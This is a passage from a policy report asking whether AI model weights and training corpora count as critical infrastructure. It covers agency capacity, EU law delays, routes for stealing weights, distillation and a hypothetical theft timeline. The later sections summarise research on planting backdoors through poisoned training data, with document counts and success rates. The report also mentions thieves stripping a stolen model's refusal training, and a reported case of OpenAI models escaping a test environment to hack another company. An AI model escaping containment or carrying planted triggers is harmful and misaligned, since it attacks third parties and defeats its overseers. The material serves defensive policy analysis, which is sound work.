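CISA must run these councils and provide most of the free help that sector members can request. It lost about a third of its staff during the first year of the second Trump administration (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). In Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025), Mark Montgomery, who directs a project that continues the work of a congressional commission on cybersecurity, called the unplanned losses "kind of a jailbreak" and said that a disproportionate number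 of senior executives had left. The administration's budget request also proposed cuts to the team writing the incident-reporting rule, which CISA then did not finish on time.

By November 2025, about 40% of posts in key mission areas at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were vacant, according to a staff memo from its acting director obtained by Cybersecurity Dive. A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security in 2026 worsened the shortage. Nick Andersen, who had since become acting director, told a House committee that about 60% of the workforce was on furlough and that CISA had 1,000 vacancies. Six members of a team that hunts for intruders had resigned in a single day, The Record reported.

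CISA has begun hiring again, but the administration's budget proposal for 2027 would give it $386 million less than it had in 2025. In June 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin promised to refill about 600 posts and admitted that CISA was "about half-staffed from what we need to be". By September, about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances, enough to fill a quarter of the vacancies that Andersen had described.

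The cuts have also affected the help that companies receive. In late August CISA dropped six types of free cybersecurity assessment that its regional staff had offered to infrastructure operators. It called them redundant, though McKay notes that the agency was short of people and money. Andersen also wants new infrastructure advisers to be generalists (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). An agency with few staff can send generalists to a crisis in any sector, but an AI developer asking how to protect its weights would find fewer advisers who understood its business.

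The administration wants states to do more of the work. State technology and security officials say they need more money, staff and training to protect water, energy and health care, as Jones (2026) reports in *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat*.

CISA has responded to its shortages by choosing whom to help first. In November it picked about 100 companies for talks about strengthening their systems, as Starks (2026) describes in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*. It used two lists:

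1. A government working group identified companies whose functions matter most to the economy, public health and safety, national security and defence.
2. CISA compared these with five to six years of intelligence about what foreign hackers seemed to value, including where they had already gained a foothold and where their research budgets were going.

CISA gave priority to companies that appeared on two lists, one of companies whose services the country depends on and one of likely targets. It also wants to talk to the firms those companies depend on, such as a port's electricity supplier. Being in a designated sector did not get a company onto either list. A frontier AI developer might easily make the list of targets, because spies want its weights, but it would also need to persuade officials that the country depends on its services.

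### Plans from another decade

Each sector is supposed to have a plan that sets out its main risks and how companies and agencies will deal with them. NSM-22 required an update every two years, but some sectors' plans are more than ten years old, according to *Warner Introduces Bill to Update Our Country's Cybersecurity Plans* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026). The last plan published for information technology, the sector an AI developer would most naturally join today, appears to date from 2016, six years before ChatGPT.

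Warner's bill, introduced on June 10, would give CISA nine months to update all sixteen plans with the lead agencies. CISA would then have to revise them every two years and send each new version to Congress. It would also have to assess how exposed each sector is to threats such as AI-assisted attacks and weaknesses in AI supply chains. The bill might make it harder for plans to go out of date unnoticed, because Congress would know when one was missing, but it would not require any company to follow a plan. CISA's own strategy through 2030, published in October, mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*).

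### Late laws in Europe

The European Union's NIS2 directive set binding duties for whole sectors, but most member states were slow to turn it into national law. The deadline was October 17, 2024. By late November, only Belgium, Croatia, Italy and Lithuania had told the European Commission that they had fully done so. The Commission opened proceedings against the other 23 member states, and in May 2025 it sent 19 of them a formal opinion, the last step before court.

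Germany's law took effect in December 2025. By July 2026, 21 months after the deadline, the Commission had decided to take Ireland and three other states to the Court of Justice. The court can order a state to pay penalties, but a case can take a year or more.

The delay matters most in Ireland, because a cloud provider is generally regulated by the country where it has its main EU establishment. Until Ireland passes its law, an American provider based there has at most the lighter duties that remain from the 2016 directive.

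Passing a law late is a less serious failure than never passing one. Companies could read the directive and prepare, and most states did eventually act. But a new EU duty to protect model weights would probably take years to reach some developers if it came in a directive. An EU regulation would avoid that delay because it applies in every member state without national legislation.

### Electricity and banking

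Electric power is the best American example of a designated sector with strong rules and auditors who check that companies follow them. In 2019 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation announced a $10 million penalty against a utility for 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards. The case shows how much a large, well-funded company can neglect, but also that auditors were finding the problems and making the company fix them.

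The electricity industry extended its standards after attacks. In April 2013, gunmen fired on an electrical substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers. Within about a year and a half, federal regulators approved a standard that required companies to identify and protect their most important substations.

It is hard to prove that security rules for the electric grid have improved security. Hackers cut off electricity to customers in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, but through at least 2024 no cyberattack was publicly known to have done the same in the United States. The standards may be part of the reason, but so may the attackers' choices. Gaps in protection are easier to see. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in North Carolina cut power to about 45,000 customers. The physical security standard apparently didn't cover those sites because they weren't important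 enough. Dragos, a security company, reported in 2025 that Chinese hackers had spent more than 300 days inside the network of a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts.

Federal regulators examine most banks every 12 to 18 months, and since 2022 banks have had to report serious computer incidents to them within 36 hours. From 2011 to 2013, hackers working for Iranian companies flooded the websites of dozens of American financial firms with traffic. Customers sometimes could not log in, but the attackers did not get into their accounts.

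Regulation did not prevent the 2019 breach at Capital One, in which an intruder took the personal details of about 100 million Americans from data the bank stored with a cloud provider. The bank's regulator fined it $80 million the next year and supervised the repairs. A water utility that kept its default passwords would not have faced a comparable fine or supervision.

Power companies and banks had stronger protection for reasons other than their designation. One was that Congress had given their regulators clear and permanent powers over security. The EPA, by contrast, had to stretch a law about sanitary inspections, and the chemical programme had an expiry date. Regulators also need the staff and the willingness to use their powers. TSA had the power all along but did not use it until a crisis.

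Money also mattered. Many utilities can recover the cost of security through the rates that regulators let them charge, and large banks can pay for it themselves, but a town's water department often can do neither. The power industry's role in drafting its own standards probably also helped its security. One of the associations that fought the EPA in court later supported a similar arrangement for water systems, and members of Congress introduced a bill to create it in 2024.

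Frontier AI developers are few and can afford good security, so regulating them would be more like regulating large banks than thousands of small water systems. But no federal agency has clear authority to set security standards for them, or inspectors to enforce those standards.

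## Do model weights fit the definition?

The main worry about model weights is theft, but copying weights neither disables nor destroys them, so theft falls outside the literal wording of the American definition. People who want to protect weights as critical infrastructure have to argue either that a theft would hurt national security enough to count anyway, or that the country already depends so heavily on a few models that losing one would be debilitating.

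### Does theft count as incapacity?

The argument for counting theft rests on what a stolen model could do. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites Anthropic's claim that its Mythos model has found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. A foreign intelligence service that had the weights could run such a model on its own computers, where nobody would monitor it. MIRI (2024), a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, told the Department of Commerce that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The thieves could then use the model to attack hospitals and power companies before their staff had fixed the flaws, and the damage could well be debilitating.

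But the statute requires the damage to follow from the incapacity or destruction of the asset itself. In this scenario, both the original weights and the copy still work. The hospitals and power companies stop working, and they already belong to designated sectors.

A lawyer might reply that copying something can incapacitate it, in a sense, as when a thief learns a password and makes it useless. This is only partly true of weights. Once a rival has them, they no longer give the United States an advantage, but they still do everything customers pay for.

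Past practice in other sectors offers a better argument. The old chemical security programme covered plants whose chemicals terrorists might steal to make weapons, as well as plants where an attack could release poison. Stealing a few drums of chemicals doesn't stop a plant from running, and copying weapon designs doesn't stop a defence factory, yet the government helps defence companies protect their designs from foreign spies. These industries qualified because the country needs what they make, so officials never had to show that theft met the definition before extending the government's help to it. An AI developer could likewise qualify because its customers depend on it, and CISA could then help it guard its weights.

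Americans for Responsible Innovation makes its case by applying the questions that CISA proposed in 2021 for judging candidate sectors. It uses weight theft mainly to show that existing arrangements don't manage AI's risks. It bases its claim that disruption would be debilitating on how many services rely on a handful of models, so that reliance has to be enough to support the claim on its own.

### Infrastructure or secrets?

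Treating model weights as critical infrastructure because stealing them could itself cause harm would stretch the idea of infrastructure a long way. By that standard, nuclear warhead designs, code-breaking techniques, war plans and recipes for nerve agents would also qualify. Governments already protect information that is dangerous in the wrong hands through classification, security clearances, espionage laws and export controls.

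In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) draws on the theft argument to propose that the US government treat the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Developers of these models would work in government-audited data centres, and their staff would need security clearances. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Arnold, a political scientist who has also written on the harms of excessive government secrecy, compares the leading laboratories to private nuclear facilities. The proposal is coherent, but it doesn't require classifying models as infrastructure.

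Secrecy also conflicts with infrastructure policy, because officials want essential services to reach as many people as possible. In *Security*, a talk for the research group FAR.AI, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force of about 40 people on protecting models from the most capable governments, described why this is difficult. Many of the technical staff at American laboratories are not citizens, clearances take too long, and strict limits on who may know what would slow research too much. Thiergart also listed as an open question whether a developer could keep serving customers at all under the tightest security.

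The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the main danger to the country is the theft of models that developers are still testing or using only internally. These models have no outside customers, so losing one would hurt its developer but would not disrupt any bank or hospital. They would qualify as critical infrastructure if the definition were based on the risk of theft, but not if it were based on how much others depend on them.

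The theft argument also applies to releasing open-weight models. If it would be debilitating for an adversary to obtain a set of weights, publishing them would be at least as bad. A government that designated one company's weights on this ground would have trouble explaining why another company could release a similar model to everyone.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects to the emphasis on closed models. It warns that concentrating on the frontier could distract from basic measures such as authentication, resistance to phishing and checks on software suppliers. The water controller in Aliquippa apparently still had its factory password, which an attacker could guess without a stolen frontier model.

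### What happens when a model disappears?

The dependence argument had an accidental test on June 12, 2026, when Anthropic received a US government order under export control rules that barred all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also applied to foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. Fortune (2026) reported that its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

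Two leading models became unavailable in one evening, without warning to users. There is no sign that this caused national disruption, but it was an easy test. The models were new, so few customers had had time to build essential services around them, and those who had could switch to an older model from the same company. An order covering every Anthropic model would have been much more disruptive.

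Ordinary outages give similar evidence. On June 10, 2025, OpenAI's services failed for much of the day after a routine update disconnected many of its graphics processors from the network. Users complained and some businesses lost work, but nothing on the scale of a blackout followed. A year earlier, on June 4, 2024, ChatGPT went down for several hours, and two rival services, Claude and Perplexity, had problems the same morning. Some reporters suspected that people switching from ChatGPT had overloaded them. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at once, so switching from one to the other did not help.

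All of these outages were short, so they provide little evidence of what would happen if a model disappeared for a month or during a war.

### How much depends on a few models?

Americans for Responsible Innovation has collected evidence that AI is widely used. In a 2024 survey, 64% of federal employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week. In a 2025 survey, 51% of professional programmers used AI tools every day. The Food and Drug Administration uses AI to review drug applications, and the military has used it for targeting in Iran. The surveys are old by AI standards, and use has certainly grown since.

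But use is different from dependence. A programmer who loses an AI assistant works more slowly but still writes the software. A 2025 MIT study that the same group cites found that 60% of surveyed organisations had evaluated AI systems built for businesses, but only 5% had put one into production. An organisation would depend on AI if it had dismissed the people who used to do the work, or had taken on more work than those people could do. There seem to be no good national figures on how often that has happened.

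Military use is the most serious case, since national security is one of the interests the definition covers. An armed force that planned operations around one model could be in serious difficulty if the model failed during a campaign. But armed forces can keep their own copies on classified networks, which a commercial outage would not necessarily reach.

Concentration makes a different kind of failure possible. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology warns of "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same model and so make the same mistake at the same time. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error stopped the instructions from running. The attacker altered a tool built around a model, not the weights themselves, but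 a secret change to a popular model's weights could spread just as widely. Such corruption comes closer to "incapacity" than copying does.

### How easily can users switch?

For someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters, switching takes a few minutes. A business that has built a model into its own software has more to do:

1. It needs an account with another supplier, and possibly a new contract and a security review.
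2. Its programmers point the software at the new model and rewrite the instructions, because models respond differently to the same wording.
3. Staff test the results again. A marketing firm might do this in an afternoon, but a hospital that checks a tool against patient records could need months.

Companies occasionally change model suppliers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found in a 2025 survey that 11% of the teams it asked had switched in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. It also estimated that OpenAI's share of business use had fallen from half to a quarter in about two years. The market leader can evidently lose much of its market share without noticeable harm to the economy, at least when the loss is gradual.

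If one developer's service suddenly failed, its competitors might not have enough computing power to replace it. Suppose three developers each have enough chips to serve 100 units of demand and each serves 80, so total demand is 240. If one developer's data centres go down, the other two can serve at most 200, leaving 40 units, a sixth of the total, unserved. If the developer loses only its weights, its chips still work, and it could use them to run an open-weight model or rent them to its competitors. Capacity would still be 300 and, after some confusion, everyone could get service of some kind.

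Lost computing power is harder to replace than lost weights. An attacker would have to destroy or corrupt every copy of a model, including backups, to wipe it out.

Thiergart describes one situation in which losing weights might do permanent damage. If AI models came to do most AI research, progress could become so fast that a country whose leading model was sabotaged for a few weeks might never catch up. Closely matched rivals would then have more reason to sabotage each other than to steal. Such sabotage fits "incapacity or destruction" better than any theft does. But this scenario depends on a forecast about how quickly research would accelerate, and Thiergart admits that nobody knows how long a delay would leave a country permanently behind.

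### How long does a set of weights stay special?

Stolen weights lose value as open-weight models catch up. MIRI compared GPT-3.5, which it dated to March 2022, with Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model of similar ability from December 2023, and concluded that open models were roughly two years behind. The gap has since shrunk. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public, and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

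The three-month gap is an average over many skills, and it is wider in cybersecurity, the skill that matters most to the national security argument. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in that skill. A thief gains a longer lead by stealing a model before its release. If a thief takes a model three months before release and open models match it three months after, the thief has a six-month lead over people who wait for an open model.

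Within months of a model's designation, anyone might be able to download an equally capable one, which strengthens the case for protecting developers instead of particular files. Theft could still be harmful, because a state that kept stealing each new model could stay ahead of the freely available ones indefinitely.

### Who could steal them?

RAND's 2024 study identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Attackers can run code on the developer's machines, use stolen credentials, subvert the access control system or bypass it. They can reach data or networks that the developer thought were closed, break into buildings, tamper with suppliers' products, or bribe and coerce staff. The last category covers attacks specific to AI, such as extracting information through the model's answers.

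RAND also set out five security levels, each named for the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop. RAND's budgets are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attackers the defences should stop | Resources behind the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
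| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence services on routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable governments, on operations they treat as a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Developers do not appear to publish ratings of themselves on this scale. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few were starting on SL4 and some were well below the rest. The same month, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls to protect its weights, but said they were not meant to stop the most sophisticated attackers. Developers have had a year and a half to improve since then, but attackers have improved too. RAND set its budgets on the assumption that people would do the hacking. If AI can do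 much of a specialist's work, the same money buys a stronger attack, and a developer whose security has not improved now rates lower on the scale.

One of Anthropic's controls limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Copying a two-terabyte file through a connection capped at one megabit per second would take about 185 days, and the file would be out of date by then. The same connection could still carry about thirty answers of a thousand tokens each every second, because text takes up little space. A large service would need many such connections, which a thief could also use, so the limit helps most when a developer also monitors the total data leaving across all of them.

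Confirmed thefts of weights are rare. MIRI names two early leaks, of Meta's LLaMA-1 in 2023 and of a model from the French developer Mistral, which someone posted anonymously to the message board 4chan. No public report from 2025 or 2026 appears to confirm the theft of a frontier model's weights, although several incidents came close to the companies that hold them:

- In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about AI. Thiergart mentions more than 500 stolen documents, on chip design.
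- In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026).
- In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reached its weights, TechSpot reported, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty.
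- The same month, a security start-up called Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet, Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said it had not exposed any weights.

The short list is only mildly reassuring, because a skilled thief leaves the original in place and the developer may never find out. Arnold cites a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which judged that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to some laboratories' most important secrets, including weights. Gladstone inferred this from weak defences and did not document a particular theft.

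### Copying a model without its weights

Competitors can also use distillation to copy much of what a model does without entering the developer's systems. They open accounts, ask the model a very large number of questions, and train their own model on the answers. In early 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web. That is about 670 per account, which an ordinary office worker might reach in a few months.

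On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed a memorandum accusing entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised that the government would tell American companies who was behind the campaigns and how they worked, help the companies coordinate, develop good defensive practices with them, and explore ways to hold those responsible accountable. The memorandum does not bind anyone outside the government. Kratsios acknowledged that the copies do not match the full abilities of the originals, the Washington Examiner reported in *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

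Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* noted that most of the evidence had come from the companies complaining, and that nobody outside knew how much any Chinese laboratory relied on distillation. In September, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI said in a joint advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy.

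Designating weights would not prevent distillation, because the copier never takes the file. The service keeps running, and the copier may be a paying customer. Distillation also makes guarding the weights less useful, since a rival who can't steal a model can still imitate much of it. The weights are still worth protecting because imitation is slow and incomplete, and because a thief with the file can run the model without an account that the developer could close.

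The agencies wrote their advisory even though AI is not a designated sector, which suggests that the government can already share this kind of intelligence with developers. Sharing between companies is harder. A Just Security article reports that they exchange little about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, because they are unsure what antitrust law allows. The article recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance, as they did for cybersecurity information in 2014. Designating a sector would not by itself settle what antitrust law allows.

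### One theft, hour by hour

Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals an engineer's login at a large American developer. Over ten days, it copies out a two-terabyte frontier model at a steady 18.5 megabits per second, about as much bandwidth as four people use to stream films. Nothing stops running, and nobody has been harmed yet.

An analyst notices odd traffic on a Monday morning, two weeks after someone finished copying a developer's model weights. By noon the security team is confident that the weights were taken. In this hypothetical case, European regulators treat the developer as a large cloud provider, a country with a NIS2 law in force has jurisdiction over it, and CISA's incident-reporting rule under CIRCIA has taken effect much as proposed.

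| Time | Under NIS2 | Under CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|
| Monday noon | The clock starts when the company becomes aware of a significant incident | The clock starts when the company reasonably believes that a qualifying incident has happened |
| Tuesday noon (24 hours) | Early warning due, noting a suspected malicious attack | Nothing due, unless the thief has demanded a ransom and the company paid it 24 hours earlier |
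| Wednesday noon (48 hours) | The national response team should have replied, if it can | Nothing due |
| Thursday noon (72 hours) | Fuller notification due, with a first assessment and technical traces | Report due, describing the affected systems, the dates, the attacker's methods and the information taken |
| Friday noon (96 hours) | Further updates if the authorities ask | CISA should have passed the report to other relevant agencies |
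| A month after the fuller notification | Final report due, or a progress report if the incident continues | Updates due whenever the company learns something substantial |

Both laws would probably cover this theft even though nothing stopped running.

In early December 2026, the developer would not have to report the incident to CISA, because CISA's rule is still unfinished. If the developer chose to report, it would use the voluntary form that CISA revised on November 9. According to Mascellino, the form now asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider.

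CIRCIA could not have prevented the theft, since it contains no security requirements. NIS2 might have made the theft harder, because Article 21 covers access control and strong authentication, and a stolen password alone should not open a system that also requires a physical key. A determined intelligence service could probably still have found another route. A cap on outgoing traffic might have stopped the copying in its first days, but neither law specifically requires one.

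By the time both reports arrived on Thursday, the thief would have had the complete file for seventeen days. Nobody could get the copy back, but after reading the reports, other developers could look for the same intruder in their own networks, and software companies could hurry to fix the flaws that the stolen model was best at finding.

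## Do training corpora fit the definition?

Most training corpora fit the American definition even less well than model weights do, since a finished model no longer needs its corpus and rivals can collect much of the same text without stealing it. The greater danger than loss or theft is that somebody corrupts the data and nobody notices until a model trained on it misbehaves. Much of the data exposed to corruption comes from public sources that no AI company owns, so designating AI companies would not cover those sources.

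### Four kinds of training data

Developers train a chatbot in stages. During pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict text from an enormous general corpus. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous ones.

Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, which are automatically collected copies of web pages. Common Crawl, an American non-profit founded in 2007, publishes its crawls for free. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplied 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open corpus, while Wikipedia supplied 0.067%. The archive would be hard to lose, since Amazon hosts it and many developers hold copies. But it would also be hard to recreate, because old pages vanish, newer ones increasingly contain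 AI-written text, and many websites now restrict crawlers. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, found that new restrictions had closed off more than 28% of the most actively maintained sources in one widely used corpus within about a year.

Developers also license books, news archives and specialist databases. The publisher keeps the original, so a developer that loses its copy can usually get another.

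Fine-tuning relies on human feedback, which is people's ratings and corrections of a model's answers, and on synthetic data, which other models generate. The developer or its contractor normally owns both. They are expensive for their size, but a developer could probably rebuild them within months.

Scientific and government datasets are the hardest to replace. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 200,000 experimentally determined structures. The archive's American managers have estimated that determining one structure costs about $100,000 on average, so repeating the work would cost more than $20 billion. AI weather models learn from decades of past observations, which cannot be collected again at any price.

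| Kind of data | Usual owner | Can it be replaced? | Effect of losing it | Effect of corrupting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web crawls | Nobody owns the whole; non-profits and developers hold copies | Mostly, though old pages may be gone | Delays new models | Could reach several developers' models |
| Licensed collections | Publishers and data companies | Yes, from the publisher | A commercial loss | Reaches the models of whoever licensed it |
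| Human feedback and synthetic data | Developers and contractors | Yes, at a cost | Delays new models | Directly changes how one developer's models behave |
| Scientific and government datasets | Agencies, universities and international partnerships | Sometimes never | Damages research, with or without AI | Misleads scientists as well as models |

Scientific and government datasets come closest to meeting the definition, but even if they were lost, most of the harm would take years to appear. The Protein Data Bank's partners also keep copies in the United States, Europe and Japan. A likelier threat than an attack is that the owner stops funding the data or deletes it. In early 2025, American health agencies took down public datasets to comply with President Trump's order on gender, and a federal judge told them to restore some of the material. Designation helps owners resist attackers, but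 it would not stop an owner from deleting its data or ending the funding.

### How much bad data does it take?

For years, researchers who studied data poisoning simply assumed that an attacker could get bad examples into a corpus. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, tested that assumption on ten popular datasets. They found two weaknesses:

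- Some datasets are only lists of web addresses. Whatever is at an address can change between the day somebody compiles the list and the day a developer downloads the contents. The researchers calculated that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections.
- Wikipedia publishes copies of itself on a predictable schedule. A false edit that editors would soon remove could survive in the published copy if it was there at the right moment.

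The researchers warned the maintainers instead of carrying out the attacks, and those responsible for six of the ten datasets added checks that reveal whether a file has changed. The maintainers of these free datasets had to make the repairs, although the companies training on them had the most money at stake.

The next uncertainty was how much bad data an attacker would need. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) presents evidence against this. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights.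 They inserted 100, 250 or 500 bad documents at random points in each model's training data. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, although the largest models had read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The arithmetic for the largest model shows how small the dose was:

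- It trained on about 260 billion tokens.
- The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in all.
- That is 0.00016% of the corpus. At the 0.1% share of earlier studies, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The team got similar results when it fine-tuned existing models, even after increasing the clean data a hundredfold.

The study has important limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and would be more of a nuisance than a catastrophe. The largest model was far smaller than a frontier model, and the team did not apply the fine-tuning that turns pretrained models into products. Further training on clean data weakened a second type of planted behaviour.

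### Results from 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that poison from pretraining can survive the later stages of training. They planted text in the pretraining data of three small models, then fine-tuned each with clean data into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. The text was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command when it met a certain cue. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned and the more effective of two kinds of cue, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests. The smallest, with 0.6 billion, did so on 13.1%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning.

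Much smaller doses had little effect. With 2,500 bad documents and the less effective cue, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of test requests, a result from a single training run. The 2025 team needed only a tenth as many documents to produce gibberish. More complicated behaviour apparently takes more poison, which is somewhat reassuring, but Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they could afford to train.

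Graf and colleagues got a less alarming result with planted opinions, such as a preference for one of two rival companies. They estimated that, after the usual filtering, 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents could contain text that an outsider had added to someone else's web page. That is nearly twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. To get 250 such documents into a corpus, an attacker would have to try 100,000 to a million pages, which automated software makes feasible. The planted preference showed clearly after pretraining, but fine-tuning removed more than 85% of the effect in the two largest models, which had only 709 million and 1.3 billion weights.

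For some kinds of poisoning, the share of poisoned examples still matters. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) hid a liking for a particular country or person in fine-tuning data that seemed only to teach short answers. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000, both 40%. Adding clean data would dilute this kind of attack but might do little against the kind Souly and colleagues studied.

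Random corruption can also make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how well models predicted clean text after training on partly corrupted data. The damage roughly followed a power law with a fractional exponent, Δ = Cεᵃ, where Δ is the damage, ε is the corrupted share, and C and a are fitted constants that both rose with model size. In a simple mathematical account of learning, the exponent is instead 2, so cutting the corrupted share from 10% to 1% should cut the damage a hundredfold. Causing this kind of damage takes far more bad data than planting a hidden trigger, and a developer would be more likely to notice it.

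Outside the laboratory, the closest thing to a large poisoning campaign is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Some of the chatbots search the live web, so they could have found the articles there rather than in their training data.

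### Can developers filter it out?

Developers already filter their corpora for quality, but deliberate poisoning is harder to catch. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning poisoned data, and none reliably stopped the attack, even when the filtering model was told exactly how the attack worked. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that most of the screening methods it tested caught none of the 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 ordinary ones. These examples were designed to make a model reveal a company's private training data, so a crowd worker's corrupted contribution can leak secrets as well as make the model less accurate.

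*TraceGuard* (2026) reports better results for image-caption datasets, where a filter suppressed a range of attacks across 19 test configurations. The filter still sometimes discarded good data, and attackers who adapted to it remained a problem. Because clean data is hard to guarantee, Hu and colleagues recommend also checking an agent's commands before they run and limiting what it can do.

### Does corruption count as incapacity?

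A corpus with 250 poisoned documents is still usable, and so is a model trained on it until somebody triggers the planted behaviour. To meet the 2001 definition, the corruption would have to disable a model on which the country relied heavily, and there is little evidence yet that the country relies on any model that much.

The best argument for counting corruption is that one attack could affect several models. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the few companies behind the leading models use substantially overlapping training data. If several rival models had learned the same planted behaviour, a hospital could not escape it by switching between them. How likely this is depends on how differently the companies filter their data, which they mostly keep secret.

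Repair would also be slow. An operator can restore a hacked server from a backup, but a developer that finds poison in its pretraining data may have to retrain the model, or fine-tune it and hope that this removes the behaviour the poison caused.

### Sources that no AI company controls

Americans for Responsible Innovation names data poisoning among the main threats to AI, but its proposed sector would mostly leave out the shared sources of training data. The sector covers only organisations whose main purpose is AI, and its inventory omits corpora. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, exists to publish an encyclopaedia, and Common Crawl serves search researchers and linguists as well as AI developers.

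Common Crawl is small for something so widely used. The Atlantic reported in 2025 that its founder's family foundation had provided nearly all of its funding for about fifteen years, until OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $250,000 in 2023. Card points out in *Financing Common Crawl* that it distributes only a small fraction of what is available online, not the whole internet as is sometimes assumed.

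Designating Common Crawl would have limited benefits. Like Wikimedia, it could probably already join the information technology sector and ask CISA for free help. Better security would make it harder for intruders to alter the archive, but most of the poisoned data in these experiments would arrive without a break-in, on web pages that the crawler copies faithfully.

Cheaper measures suit this problem better. For each file, maintainers can publish a hash, a short code that changes if the file does. Wikipedia can delay publishing copies until editors have reviewed recent changes. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat visitors' contributions differently from a page's main text, compare copies of the same page over time, and give less weight to sites that let anyone post without logging in. A government could pay for this work directly.

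Smaller languages need more attention, because an attacker has less genuine text to outweigh. In December 2024, Common Crawl began inviting speakers of languages other than English to suggest websites. That should make its archive more balanced, but the suggestions also need checking because the list is open.

### What official guidance asks for

The main official advice on data poisoning is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with CISA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice is voluntary, and in its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA only "encouraged" owners of critical infrastructure to review it.

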